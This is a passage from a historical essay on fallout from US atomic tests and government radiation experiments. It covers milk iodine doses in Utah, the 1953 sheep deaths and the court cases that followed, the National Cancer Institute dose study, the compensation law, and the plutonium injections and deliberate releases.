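The worst day for St George was 19 May 1953, when the AEC fired a bomb called Harry from a 300-foot tower. A fireball that close to the ground sucks up soil and steel, and much of the radioactive material sticks to heavy particles that soon fall out. The AEC asked people in St George to stay indoors for a few hours, and monitors had cars washed. A day and a half after the explosion, the gamma radiation over open fields near the town was still 16 milliroentgens an hour. (A roentgen measures gamma rays in air, and a person exposed to one roentgen absorbs roughly one rad.)

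Staying indoors did not protect people from fallout in milk. Most families in south-western Utah drank milk from their own cows or a neighbour's, but when the Public Health Service sampled milk in St George in 1953, it bought a carton from a shop. Its monitors also treated milk with perchloric acid before measuring its radioactivity. One of them, Morgan Seal, later said this completely removed any iodine.

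Harold Knapp, an analyst in the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch, worked out the missing figure almost ten years later. During the 1962 tests, monitors had measured both the gamma rays over pastures and the iodine in local milk. Knapp applied the ratio between them to the gamma readings from 1953. He estimated that Harry might have given children in St George 120 to 440 rad to the thyroid. According to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, who work for a research group critical of the weapons programme, the AEC tried to suppress his report. The AEC finally released the report with a note from a review committee advising "considerable reservation" about the conclusions. Some caution was fair, since nobody had properly measured the milk in 1953. But in 1966 another AEC study put the dose to infants in St George at 120 rad, the bottom of Knapp's range.

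The AEC can plead ignorance about the earliest tests, but less easily about the later ones. Hanford's scientists had understood since about 1950 that radioactive iodine could reach people through milk. In 1953 they found iodine in the milk of sheep that had eaten it, and inferred that it would turn up in dairy products. In 1955 Herbert Parker and two Hanford colleagues told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine in air was about ten thousand times too high for people who drank milk from contaminated pasture. Their paper was public, but the AEC went on testing above ground in Nevada for several more years. Britain acted on the same knowledge in 1957, when officials had farmers dump the milk from 200 square miles after a reactor fire at Windscale released around 20,000 curies of iodine.

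American officials never gave such an order for fallout from the Nevada tests. In 1962, when iodine in Utah's milk exceeded the new federal guidelines, state officials diverted some of it from the market. The Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the AEC's chairman and the Secretary of Defense, then announced that the guidelines should not apply to fallout without further study. It argued that doses many times higher would cause no detectable increase in disease, and that countermeasures might do more harm than good. The council's chairman later said diverting milk would have caused malnutrition, which is a weak argument because children could have drunk powdered milk for a few weeks while the iodine decayed.

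### Film makers and dairy farmers

At a Senate hearing in October 1997, Senator Tom Harkin complained that the government had "protected rolls of film, but not the lives of our kids" (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60*, 1998). He was referring to a mostly true story, then newly prominent, that the AEC had warned photographic companies about fallout while telling the public there was no danger.

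Fallout from the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, contaminated corn husks in Indiana, and packing material made from the husks fogged Kodak's X-ray film. In January 1951, after the first Nevada test, Kodak's Geiger counters read 25 times above normal when snow fell at its headquarters in Rochester, New York. *A-bomb tests sent radiation by snow throughout Northeast* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a speech by Merril Eisenbud, who worked in the AEC's New York office, recalling that a project director at the University of Rochester had called to ask what to do. Kodak threatened to sue, and the AEC agreed to give it advance information about tests and expected fallout.

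The best evidence of what the companies received is *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (Eisenbud, 1954). In it, Eisenbud told the AEC's head of biology and medicine that his office gave secret and confidential information to a committee of industry scientists with security clearances, and less sensitive information to the trade association. During the spring tests of 1953, when fallout from the Harry test hit St George, his staff talked to the association every day for several days after each explosion. They told it the predicted path of the cloud and the areas where fallout was likely to come down, with or without rain.

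The service was worse in 1954. Warnings usually arrived after contamination had begun, and contaminated water forced one company to shut down twice when the AEC had predicted no significant fallout. Kodak put its measurable losses since the beginning of 1951 at $276,701.

Eisenbud's memo is better evidence than the confirmation reported in *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout* (Wald, 1997). That confirmation came from a trade association official who had joined the association only in 1967. Kodak's spokesman said nobody still at the company knew whether it had received warnings.

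The warnings do not prove that officials thought people were in danger, because a speck of fallout can ruin film without being much of a hazard. But dairy farmers could have used the same forecasts. Just as a film company could store contaminated materials until the iodine decayed, a farmer could have fed his cows stored hay or sold the milk for cheese. Secrecy did not require the AEC to leave farmers out. The agency had found a way to share secret test dates with manufacturers, and once a bomb had gone off in view of Las Vegas, a warning about pasture would have revealed little more.

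### The sheep deaths of 1953

Ranchers from around Cedar City, Utah, wintered their sheep in Nevada and walked them home in spring for lambing and shearing. In *Bulloch v. United States* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found that 11,710 sheep were grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site in the spring of 1953. Most of the fallout on their range came from two bombs, the 24.4-kiloton Nancy on 24 March, whose cloud went north, and the 32.4-kiloton Harry, whose cloud went east. By the end of the summer, 1,420 lambing ewes (12 per cent of the sheep) and 2,970 new lambs had died.

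The ranchers saw burns on the animals' faces and lips, and wool coming off in clumps. The AEC and the Public Health Service sent veterinarians in early June, but the carcasses were gone by then and they could examine only some of the survivors. Monroe Holmes, of the Public Health Service, reported that most of the lambs had been born dead, at full term but about half the normal size. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian, found radioactivity in the sheep's kidneys, spleen, ribs and liver as well as the thyroid, and judged that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". R. E. Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores looked exactly like the burns on cattle near the 1945 test. He also noted that one owner had moved his flock out of the area in February, before the tests, and had seen no such illness. This comparison is evidence against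 a general disease or a bad winter as the cause, but it rests on one flock, which had also missed the last weeks of poor grazing.

Kichas (2015), in *Downwind in Utah*, writes that the AEC immediately classified the veterinarians' reports and organised a second investigation by people with closer ties to the agency, who concentrated on malnutrition. Stephen Brower, the local agricultural agent, recalled that Paul Pearson, a senior AEC biologist, told him the agency could not risk setting a precedent by paying for the sheep but might help fund a study of the range. The AEC later provided $25,000 for such a study. In January 1954 it announced that radioactivity "was not responsible" for the deaths. The Public Health Service formally agreed, though some of its staff seem to have had serious doubts.

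The AEC relied mainly on its estimates of dose. Its staff had reported in November 1953 that the total gamma dose where the sheep had grazed "would not exceed 5 roentgens". In the same report they gave readings of 2 to 4 milliroentgens an hour on the backs of surviving sheep, but left out that these dated from 26 days after exposure. Fallout is far more intense at first, and its radiation falls off roughly as time to the power of −1.2. If the reading is *R* at a time *t* after the explosion, and the fallout arrived at time *a*, the total dose is therefore about

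5 × *R* × *t* × (*t*/*a*)^0.2.

A reading of 4 milliroentgens per hour, taken 26 days (624 hours) after a test whose fallout arrived in five hours, corresponds to an exposure of about 33 roentgens, more than six times the AEC's maximum. The district court put the likely range at 30 to 100 roentgens, and possibly higher.

An external dose of 33 roentgens would not kill a healthy sheep, so the question was whether the animals had died from fallout they had eaten. AEC scientists calculated the thyroid dose and found it too small to explain the deaths. *Some Further Considerations of Radiation Damage to Sheep from Fall-out*, an internal paper from the time, objected that the thyroid dose was only one of several and that the bone marrow dose was probably more important. Veenstra made a similar criticism in 1955. The AEC's experiments had tested iodine and skin burns separately on healthy animals,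 whereas the Utah ewes had been weak, pregnant and exposed to everything in the fallout at once.

The ranchers sued that year and lost in *Bulloch v. United States* (1956). Judge Sherman Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found that the AEC had given the herders no warning and had not tried to find out where the sheep were. But the government's experts were confident that radiation could not have caused the losses, two of the three veterinarians who had suspected it seemed to have changed their minds, and the herders and their dogs and horses were unharmed. The government blamed cold weather, poor feed and disease. Christensen found that radiation had not caused the losses, but he did not decide what had, and he later recalled being troubled by how poorly the government had proved any other cause. He ruled that the ranchers had not established negligence, because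 the fallout had posed no substantial danger to the sheep. Kichas and Seegmiller both write, incorrectly, that he found the government negligent.

### Fraud on the court

In 1979 congressional committees held hearings on the tests, and the government released many classified records. Knapp, who had left the AEC, reanalyzed the sheep deaths for one of the committees. He argued that the ewes had most likely died because they ate plants contaminated with a mixture of fission products, which exposed their guts to beta radiation. The ranchers went back to court, and in 1982 Christensen, now a senior judge, ruled that the government had deceived him.

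He was particularly troubled by an experiment at Hanford, where before 1953 the veterinarian Leo Bustad had fed iodine-131 to pregnant ewes. Six ewes given 240 microcuries a day for 450 days bore nine lambs. Four were stillborn, the others weighed about half as much as normal, and the mothers had too little milk. Holmes had described almost the same effects in Utah. At the trial, however, the government had relied on another report, in which Bustad wrote that he had found none of the irradiated Hanford animals' injuries in the Utah sheep. That report mentioned the lamb study only in its references. Bustad explained that the AEC had asked him to consider only premature births. But only about 20 of the ranchers' lambs were premature, while more than 2,300 had died after a full-term pregnancy.

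Christensen also found that the government had pressured witnesses. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian helping the government's lawyers, wrote to Veenstra that he "shouldn't like to go into this thing divided within our own Corps". He sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing Thompsett's opinion. Thompsett, who depended on the AEC for much of his income, signed it with minor changes. When the ranchers' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed, although Veenstra still did.

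Christensen saw "no centralized planning in high places" and no motive beyond protecting the tests, but he called this conduct a fraud on the court and ordered a new trial. He did not decide what had killed the sheep. Two government-funded scientists had calculated far lower doses than Knapp had. They accepted his formulas but disputed the numbers he put into them, and Christensen left that question for the retrial.

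The retrial never took place because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed Christensen in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), with two judges dissenting. The majority held that the ranchers had access to all the data in 1956 and had chosen how to use it. The ranchers had in fact obtained Veenstra's and Thompsett's original reports from an AEC office before the trial. The majority also accepted the government witnesses' testimony that nobody had pressed them, but did not discuss Trum's model letter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1986.

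The majority was wrong on at least one point. It said the government could not have concealed at the trial that some small areas received much heavier fallout than their surroundings, because no one knew this before 1957. But in April 1953 a thunderstorm brought down fallout around Albany, New York, and students found readings up to 1,000 times normal. *Science* published an account in May 1954, and the AEC itself called it "a small area of very intense fallout" the following month.

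The best evidence for the government's account of the deaths was that the Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not. This makes it unlikely that iodine alone killed the Utah animals, but it does not rule out Knapp's explanation, which involves the gut rather than the thyroid. Underfeeding can also cause ewes to have small, weak lambs and little milk. Other tests found no radiation injury in the tissues of the Utah sheep, but most of the sheep tested were survivors, which may have grazed on cleaner ground. The evidence did not justify the certainty the AEC expressed in 1954, though the ranchers did not prove their case either.

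### Allen v. United States

People downwind began their own lawsuit in August 1979. By then Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, had released many of the once-secret records, and President Carter had set up a task force to consider compensation. In January 1980 the task force unanimously advised the government not to fight the claims in court. It thought that fallout had "in all probability caused a small number of cases of death or disease", and that no individual could meet the ordinary standard of proof. Stranaham reports that the White House kept the advice confidential, though it leaked within two days. The Justice Department then put the task force's chairman, William Schaffer, in charge of preparing the defence. He did this for a year while still believing in compensation.

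A House subcommittee was harsher that August. According to the Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*, the subcommittee found that the AEC's conflicting duties had led it to favor promoting the tests over controlling their risks, and that the AEC's successors still had the same conflict.

The lawsuit had 1,192 plaintiffs, and the lawyers selected 24 claims to try first as a guide to the rest. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah heard 98 witnesses over three months in late 1982 and issued his ruling, *Allen v. United States*, in May 1984. He found for the plaintiffs in nine claims, mostly cases of leukaemia, and for the government in 14, and left one open. He held the government responsible for failing to monitor people's exposure properly and failing to tell them how to reduce it. The failures he listed included a decision not to test milk, "in order to avoid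 arousing public concern".

The government appealed, arguing that it was immune even if it had been careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, much as they could sue a private employer. But it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that involves a policy choice, even if officials abuse their discretion. The exclusion is meant to stop judges from second-guessing political decisions through negligence suits. Jenkins had reasoned that the decision to test bombs was a policy choice, but that carrying out the safety programme was not. A month after his ruling, in a case about aircraft inspections, the Supreme Court rejected any such distinction between high-level and low-level decisions.

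In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards because Congress had told the AEC to protect health but had let it decide how, and nobody could point to a specific instruction that the test staff had disobeyed. The court thought the plaintiffs were "probably" right that the government could have made better plans, but said this was not enough. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result because he thought the Supreme Court had left no choice, but he complained that the old rule that "the king can do no wrong" still held in all but trivial matters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, according to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

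The exception gave especially strong protection to an agency that regulated itself. The AEC wrote the safety rules for the tests, so in practice people could sue it only for breaking rules it had chosen to make. The government might have been liable for failing to test the milk on every farm near St George if the AEC had required its monitors to do so, but the AEC had no such rule, so the government was immune.

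### The National Cancer Institute's iodine study

In 1982 Congress directed the Department of Health and Human Services to estimate how much iodine-131 from the tests had reached Americans' thyroids and the resulting risk of cancer. The National Cancer Institute did the work but did not publish its full report until October 1997.

The study covered 90 tests. During the 1950s the AEC and the Weather Bureau put out sheets of sticky film around the country to catch fallout, and collected them every day. The institute used these measurements and rainfall records to estimate how much iodine landed in each county after each test. It then modelled how much of that iodine cows ate and passed into their milk, where the milk went, and how much of it people of different ages drank.

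The roughly 160 million people in the country at the time received an average thyroid dose of about 2 rad. Children's doses averaged between 6 and 14 rad, rising to between 27 and 112 rad in the 24 worst-affected counties. Witnesses before Congress in 1959 had estimated thyroid doses at 0.2 to 0.4 rad. Some of the highest doses occurred far from Nevada, in places where rain had washed fallout onto pasture. Four of the five worst-affected counties were in Idaho.

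In August 1997 the institute estimated that this iodine would cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers over people's lifetimes. Its later calculation gave a central estimate of 49,000 and a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because both the doses and the risk from each rad of iodine-131 are uncertain. The central estimate is about one extra cancer for every 3,300 people. Most people who developed one would survive, since about 5 to 10 per cent of thyroid cancers are fatal. The central estimate is still about 30,000 times the 1.6 thyroid cancers that the Advisory Committee expected in its group of 3,200 people near Hanford, because so many more people drank the milk.

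The study was not classified, but the institute held back the preliminary doses it had by about 1993, saying the report was unfinished. Ortmeyer and Makhijani replied that it should have told public health officials at once and corrected the figures later if necessary, since earlier screening might have saved lives. They were right about telling officials, but their point about screening is weaker. In 1999, an expert panel of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council advised against mass screening because it expected this to find many harmless lumps and lead to unnecessary operations.

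The longer delay happened before 1982. The AEC had collected the sticky film from the start of the tests, and by 1966 its own researchers had calculated high doses for children in several states. Yet no agency made a national estimate until Congress required one. The estimate then took about 15 years, even though the civilian health agency responsible for it had no weapons programme to protect.

### Leukaemia and thyroid disease in Utah

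The institute's projections came from a model, but researchers in Utah studied recorded deaths. In 1979 Joseph Lyon, an epidemiologist at the University of Utah, and his colleagues compared death rates from childhood leukaemia in the state's high-fallout counties. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the rate was 2.44 times as high among children who grew up during the tests as among those who grew up before or after (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 5.03).

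This finding helped prompt the hearings and lawsuits, but it had a serious weakness. Outside the testing period, the rate in those counties was about half the national average, which nobody could explain, and during the tests it rose only slightly above the average. Part of the increase may therefore have been a return to normal from an unusually low rate. Lyon's group also knew each child's county but not the dose the child had received, and other childhood cancers did not increase in the same way.

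A later study, published by Walter Stevens and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1990, estimated individual doses for 1,177 Utah residents who had died of leukaemia and 5,330 who had died of other causes. People with the highest doses to the bone marrow had 1.7 times the odds of leukaemia, but the confidence interval, 0.94 to 3.13, included no effect. The association was much stronger for acute leukaemia in people who were under 20 when the fallout reached them and who died before 1964, with nearly eight times the odds at the highest doses. This age group and timing are what one would expect if fallout was the cause, but the number of deaths was small and the confidence interval ran from about 2 to 32.

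In a thyroid study published in the same journal in 1993, Richard Kerber and colleagues followed 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Thyroid tumours were more common among those with higher estimated doses. But there were only 19 tumours, eight of them cancers, and the trend for cancers alone could have been due to chance. The researchers thought fallout had probably caused between one and 12 of the tumours, and between zero and six of the cancers. Their estimates depended on people remembering how much milk they or their children had drunk decades earlier.

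Together, the studies make it likely that fallout caused some leukaemia and thyroid disease in Utah. They do not support the common local belief that it caused infertility, birth defects and an epidemic of cancers of every kind.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which did roughly what Carter's task force had recommended ten years earlier. The Act apologised to people downwind and offered $50,000 to each of those who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests and had developed a listed cancer. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused it. The Act also covered uranium miners, but it left out the sheep ranchers. Its sponsor, Wayne Owens, said in Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) that this was because Congress did not want to deal with the issue.

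By September 1994 the government had approved 1,003 claims and denied 829. Congress later extended the programme to more counties, diseases and groups of workers, but let it lapse in June 2024 after the House declined to take up a wider version that the Senate had passed. By then the government had approved roughly 40,000 claims and paid about $2.6 billion, about half of it to downwinders.

In July 2025 Congress revived the Act as part of a large tax and spending law and doubled the payment to downwinders to $100,000. The law extended the eligible area to more of Nevada and Arizona and to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, which made people living near the 1945 test eligible for the first time. It also added people living near old weapons waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

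Paying by county is simple, and it spares sick people from having to prove that fallout caused their disease, which they would nearly always fail to do. But most of the money probably goes to people whose cancers had other causes. In 2005 the National Research Council advised Congress to base awards on the probability that radiation had caused each person's disease, and warned that for fallout this probability would usually be low. Congress continued to pay by county, and the list of eligible counties still does not follow the doses closely. Meagher County in Montana, one of the five worst-affected counties in the National Cancer Institute's study, is not on it.

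## Human radiation experiments, deliberate releases and the 1994 committee

Bomb tests exposed people to fallout as a by-product, but doctors working for the weapons programme also deliberately put radioactive material into hospital patients, mostly to learn how to protect the workers who made the bombs.

### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial holding all 10 milligrams of Los Alamos's plutonium burst in front of Don Mastick, a young chemist, and some of the plutonium went into his mouth. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped out Mastick's stomach but could not tell how much plutonium was left in his body. Mastick came to no harm that he knew of. But workers who painted watch dials with radium had licked their brushes and later developed bone disease and cancer. Plutonium settles in bone, as radium does, and hundreds of people would soon be handling it.

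The obvious way to measure the plutonium in a worker's body was to test his urine. If a person excretes a fraction *f* of the plutonium in the body each day, and a day's urine contains an amount *E*, the body holds about *E*/*f*. Nobody knew *f* for humans. In March 1945, estimates based on animal data suggested that some Los Alamos workers were close to 1 microgram or over it. Hempelmann proposed injecting a hospital patient with one to ten micrograms of plutonium and collecting the patient's excreta, and Robert Oppenheimer endorsed the plan. Oppenheimer had earlier written that he preferred to have such biological work done outside Los Alamos, for reasons the Advisory Committee could not determine.

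The Nuclear Museum dates the first injection to 10 April 1945, when a doctor at the Manhattan Project's hospital in Oak Ridge gave 4.7 micrograms of plutonium to Ebb Cade, a construction worker recovering from a car accident. The dose was just under the project's provisional limit of 5 micrograms in a worker's body, and about nine times the limit the AEC adopted in 1950. Cade's urine on the first day contained only about 0.1 per cent of the dose, which surprised the researchers. The result mattered to workers' safety because, if the body excretes a smaller fraction of plutonium than expected, a given urine reading means that a worker has more plutonium inside him than he has been told.

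By the summer of 1947 doctors had injected 17 more patients, 11 of them at the University of Rochester and three each at the universities of Chicago and California. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos chemist, used the results to model how excretion falls with time after exposure. Plants were still using his model, with small changes, in the 1990s.

The doctors did not expect the injections to cause immediate illness, and apparently none occurred. The danger was cancer ten or twenty years later, and the doctors tried to avoid it by choosing patients who would probably die sooner. At Chicago, where the doses were highest, all three patients were terminally ill. Elsewhere, some patients had been misdiagnosed, and a few at Rochester lived for more than 20 years. The Advisory Committee could not say whether the plutonium had harmed any particular patient. Investigators saw changes of unclear significance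 in the bones of at least two survivors and one exhumed patient.

None of the patients stood to benefit, and it is unlikely that any of them knew this. A physician who said he had injected Cade reported that Cade had not consented. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others. This was misleading, because it could not have helped the patients. According to a second-hand account, patients at California heard that the substance resembled ones doctors had used "to control growth processes", which someone with cancer would naturally have taken to mean treatment. All the evidence from Rochester suggests that the patients there knew nothing.

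The deception continued long after the war. The AEC's Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, learned of the cases in December 1972 and began looking for the patients. It found four still alive, could not trace two others, and tried to obtain the remains of the rest. By September 1973 it had exhumed one body. The researchers studied three survivors, but hid the purpose from two and misled the third. AEC officials told relatives of the dead patients that the work concerned past medical treatment. They said the same to the doctor of Elmer Allen, a survivor whom the California group had injected in July 1947.

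In 1974 the AEC's commissioners ordered an inquiry that uncovered much of this. Its investigators checked the 16 surviving medical charts for consent and found it recorded only in Allen's. Two physicians had written that he understood the procedure was experimental and agreed to it. But officials deceived his doctor 26 years later, which they would have had little reason to do if Allen had also known that the procedure was not treatment.

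Researchers also kept the argument over safe levels of plutonium inside the programme. In September 1949, American, British and Canadian experts agreed on a limit of 0.1 microgram in a worker's body, a tenth of the limit then used at Los Alamos. The following January, Langham warned the AEC that this might drastically reduce the laboratory's productivity and add millions of dollars to the cost of its new buildings. He also gave scientific reasons for thinking the limit too strict. Four days later Shields Warren, who ran the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, met Langham and three other scientists, with nobody taking minutes, and they set the limit at 0.5 microgram. The limit was still in force in 1995, so it may well have been reasonable, but at the time no outsider could tell whether they had chosen it for scientific reasons or because of the building costs.

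### Volunteers, uranium patients and schoolboys

Doctors at Rochester had shown in 1944 that researchers could ask patients before experimenting on them. To study how the body handles polonium, a radioactive metal used in the bomb's trigger, they outlined the problem to patients, said that it involved small amounts of a radioactive substance, and chose five people from those who volunteered. *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, a 1995 article in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, suggests that the doctors may even have told patients the substance was polonium, a word that was not classified until July 1945. The doctors published the results openly in 1950.

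Even though the word "plutonium" was secret, doctors could have asked patients for consent by telling them that the injection was radioactive and would do them no good, without naming the substance. The Advisory Committee made the same point, and could not explain why one hospital had asked its polonium patients for consent but not its plutonium patients.

Researchers at Rochester also injected six patients with uranium, which can damage the kidneys. They aimed to raise the dose until it caused the slightest detectable injury, which reportedly happened with the sixth patient. In Boston, from 1953 to 1957, doctors gave uranium to 11 dying patients, partly to set safety standards for workers and partly to see if it would collect in brain tumours. The investigator, William Sweet, said in 1995 that he used to tell patients everything he knew, but he cannot have told one of the 11, who arrived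 unconscious and was never identified.

Openly published research could also lack informed consent. In the 1940s and early 1950s, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fed radioactive iron and calcium to boys at the Fernald School, a state institution for children classed as mentally disabled, to study how breakfast cereal affects the absorption of minerals. The letters asking parents for permission did not mention radioactivity, so parents would have had to read the scientific journals where the results were published to learn of it. The doses were small and are unlikely to have hurt anyone.

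### The consent rule that was kept secret

When the AEC took over at the beginning of 1947, its officials had to decide what to do with the reports on the plutonium injections. Hymer Friedell, a senior doctor in the Manhattan Project, had just recommended declassifying one of them, about two of the Chicago patients, because it contained nothing that the security rules protected. An AEC declassification officer disagreed in February. The officer thought the patients had probably consented, but the report did not say so, and the public would react badly to its "coldly scientific manner". The officer also thought that without the right paperwork, the government and the researchers would be exposed to "a devastating lawsuit". The AEC classified the report again in March.

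In April the AEC made it general policy to keep human experiments secret if they might affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In July officials at Argonne asked about releasing the Chicago report and one on a California patient, since their scientists saw no danger to the national interest. The AEC refused, on the grounds that the doctors had not given the material "for therapeutic reasons".

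The AEC also tried to prevent more such experiments. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that researchers could give patients radioactive substances only if this might help the patient and two doctors certified in writing that the patient understood and was willing. In November he called for "informed consent in writing". These rules were strict for American medicine at the time, when doctors commonly experimented on patients without asking them.

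But the AEC barely circulated these rules, even among its own researchers. Its medical advisers also secretly used them to judge which old reports it could release. Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections predated the first letter and had neither a possible benefit to the patient nor documented consent, so they had to stay secret, even from the patients.

The policy also delayed the release of ordinary safety research. For a while, declassification staff counted routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. Colonel James Cooney, an AEC medical official, told them in May 1947 that only deliberate administration of a substance counted. In February 1948, Harold Hodge, Rochester's chief pharmacologist, was still trying to get a chapter on uranium declassified. He argued that none of it was human experimentation "unless you would class measuring a man's height" as such.

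Langham and the Rochester doctors completed the full account, *Distribution and Excretion of Plutonium Administered Intravenously to Man*, in 1950. Warren had it classified as confidential and limited its circulation. Plutonium plants based their safety procedures on its data, but the public could not get the report until 1971, when the scientist Patricia Durbin persuaded the AEC to relax the restriction, and even then people had to know enough to ask for it.

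### Bones under a cover story

In the 1950s the AEC wanted to know how much strontium-90 people were absorbing from bomb tests. The body stores strontium in bone, much as it does calcium. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so, unlike iodine-131, it remains a source of radiation for decades. Researchers on the AEC's study, Project Sunshine, needed human bones, especially children's, and obtained some from stillborn babies.

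The managers did not want to reveal what the bones were for, so they had researchers approach doctors they knew personally and told some of those doctors that the project was measuring natural radium. *In 1950s US Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995), a *New York Times* article based on documents the Advisory Committee had found, reports that more than 1,500 samples were collected. At a secret conference in 1955, Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said that anyone who knew how to do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country.

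Some of those involved reasoned that the radium story was not really a deception because it was partly true. The Advisory Committee easily found documents that gave public relations as a reason for the secrecy. It had more trouble finding one that gave a national security reason, and in 1995 surviving participants struggled to think of such a reason. The sampling exposed nobody to radiation, and the health question was serious. But nobody asked the parents for their children's bones, and the public did not learn that the AEC was worried enough about fallout to collect them.

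### Lanthanum at Los Alamos

The Green Run at Hanford was one of several hundred deliberate government releases of radioactive material between 1944 and the 1960s. The largest group took place in Bayo Canyon, about three miles east of the town of Los Alamos.

In a plutonium bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. To test whether the squeeze was even, scientists replaced the plutonium with another heavy metal and put radioactive lanthanum-140 in the middle. Denser metal absorbs more gamma rays, so detectors around the device could show how far the metal had been compressed in each direction. The explosion then scattered the lanthanum into the air. Los Alamos did this 244 times from 1944 to 1961, using slightly more than 1,000 curies on average, or about 250,000 in all.

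Lanthanum-140 has a half-life of only 40 hours, so the contamination faded within weeks. Several miles away, surveyors measured up to 3 milliroentgens an hour along the roads. Someone who stood at such a spot until all the lanthanum had decayed would have received

3 × 40 / ln 2 ≈ 170 milliroentgens,

or roughly 0.17 rad. This is far less than the doses near the Nevada tests. Nearer the canyon, readings reached 15 milliroentgens an hour.

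The laboratory did not systematically forecast the weather for these tests until 1949, after more than 120 of them. From then on it fired only when the wind was blowing away from Los Alamos, which usually carried the cloud north and east, where most of the people were Pueblo Indians or Spanish-speaking. The San Ildefonso pueblo is about eight miles downwind. Its residents probably received lower doses than people in Los Alamos, but many in Los Alamos worked on the bomb and knew about the tests. Many Pueblo people also worked at the laboratory, as labourers and domestic staff, and may never have been told.

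The chemists who prepared the lanthanum faced the greatest risk. Some had low white blood cell counts, and in August 1946 Hempelmann called their exposures "excessive". The laboratory stopped testing for about four months. Their recorded doses, about 10 rad a year, seem too low to have caused the low counts, and the Advisory Committee thought other chemicals were a more likely cause. In 1948 the AEC's insurance staff warned that publishing a paper on the blood counts could have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees". The AEC did not classify the paper, but it marked later ones for official use only.

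The first public mention of the lanthanum tests seems to have been a 1963 article in the laboratory's newsletter about cleaning up the canyon. By its own account, the laboratory first made a concerted effort to tell the Pueblo communities in 1994. George Voelz, a physician who worked there during some of the tests, told the Advisory Committee that the lack of communication was a mistake.

### Radiological bombs at Dugway

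The Army thought that spreading enough radioactive material over an area might drive an enemy out without killing anyone. From 1949 to 1952, its Chemical Corps carried out 65 tests at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, scattering about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum. In one test, on 22 October 1949, cluster bombs dropped from 15,000 feet spread 260 curies over 0.6 square miles, according to Deseret News' *Weapons Testing Documents Listed* (1994).

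The Chemical Corps had a panel of outside experts to check that the tests were safe for the public. Its chairman, Joseph Hamilton, had directed the plutonium injections in California and was enthusiastic about radiological weapons, but he objected to using tantalum-182, which has a half-life of about 117 days. He proposed gold-198, which has a half-life of 2.7 days. After a month, more than 80 per cent of the tantalum would remain, compared with less than a thousandth of the gold. The Army used tantalum anyway because existing reactors could make it. The panel accepted this after surveys showed that the contamination covered a limited area, and the Advisory Committee thought the panel had dealt with the health issues responsibly.

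The records contain several reasons for keeping the tests quiet, none of which concerns the Soviet Union. A memorandum prepared for President Truman called the risk "negligible" but warned that people might react badly because they did not understand radiation. Albert Olpin, president of the University of Utah and a member of the safety panel, pointed out that prospectors with Geiger counters were searching the state for uranium and might find the site by accident. Hamilton wrote that it was "imperative" to keep them out of contaminated areas because public attention would be very harmful to the programme.

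Hamilton and the Chemical Corps then concluded that announcing the tests would be safer than having a prospector discover them. Defense Department and AEC officials turned them down more than once. The AEC's medical advisers had also wanted to declassify the general subject, which newspapers were already discussing, often inaccurately. The Advisory Committee cautioned that it had found only the classification markings, not records of the decisions themselves, so officials may have had security reasons they did not write down.

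The Chemical Corps planned a 100,000-curie test for 1953, but the military lost interest and its budget shrank after the Korean War. The Dugway tests seem to have stayed formally secret until 1974, and few people heard of them before the 1990s.

Some researchers did release radioactive material with the cooperation of the people exposed. In the 1960s, researchers at a reactor site in Idaho let iodine-131 drift over pasture, and seven staff members drank milk from cows that had grazed there. The highest thyroid dose was 0.63 rad. Papers from the time describe the seven as volunteers, but no record survives of what the researchers told them.

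### How the experiments came out

In October 1986 the staff of a House subcommittee chaired by Edward Markey published the report *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*. It described the plutonium injections and other experiments on hundreds of people, using thousands of pages that the subcommittee had obtained from the Department of Energy over three years. The Los Angeles Times ran an Associated Press account of it, *Radiation Exposure Tests Used Humans*. The department replied that there was no scientific reason to expect harm to anyone it was not already monitoring, and so no need for more follow-up or compensation, and very little happened as a result of the report.

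The plutonium patients were still anonymous in 1986. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, came across a footnote about them in 1987 and spent much of the next six years finding out who they were. Her series, published in November 1993, identified several of them and described their families and medical histories. The patient coded CAL-3, for example, was Elmer Allen, a railway porter whose leg doctors amputated a few days after the injection because they suspected bone cancer.

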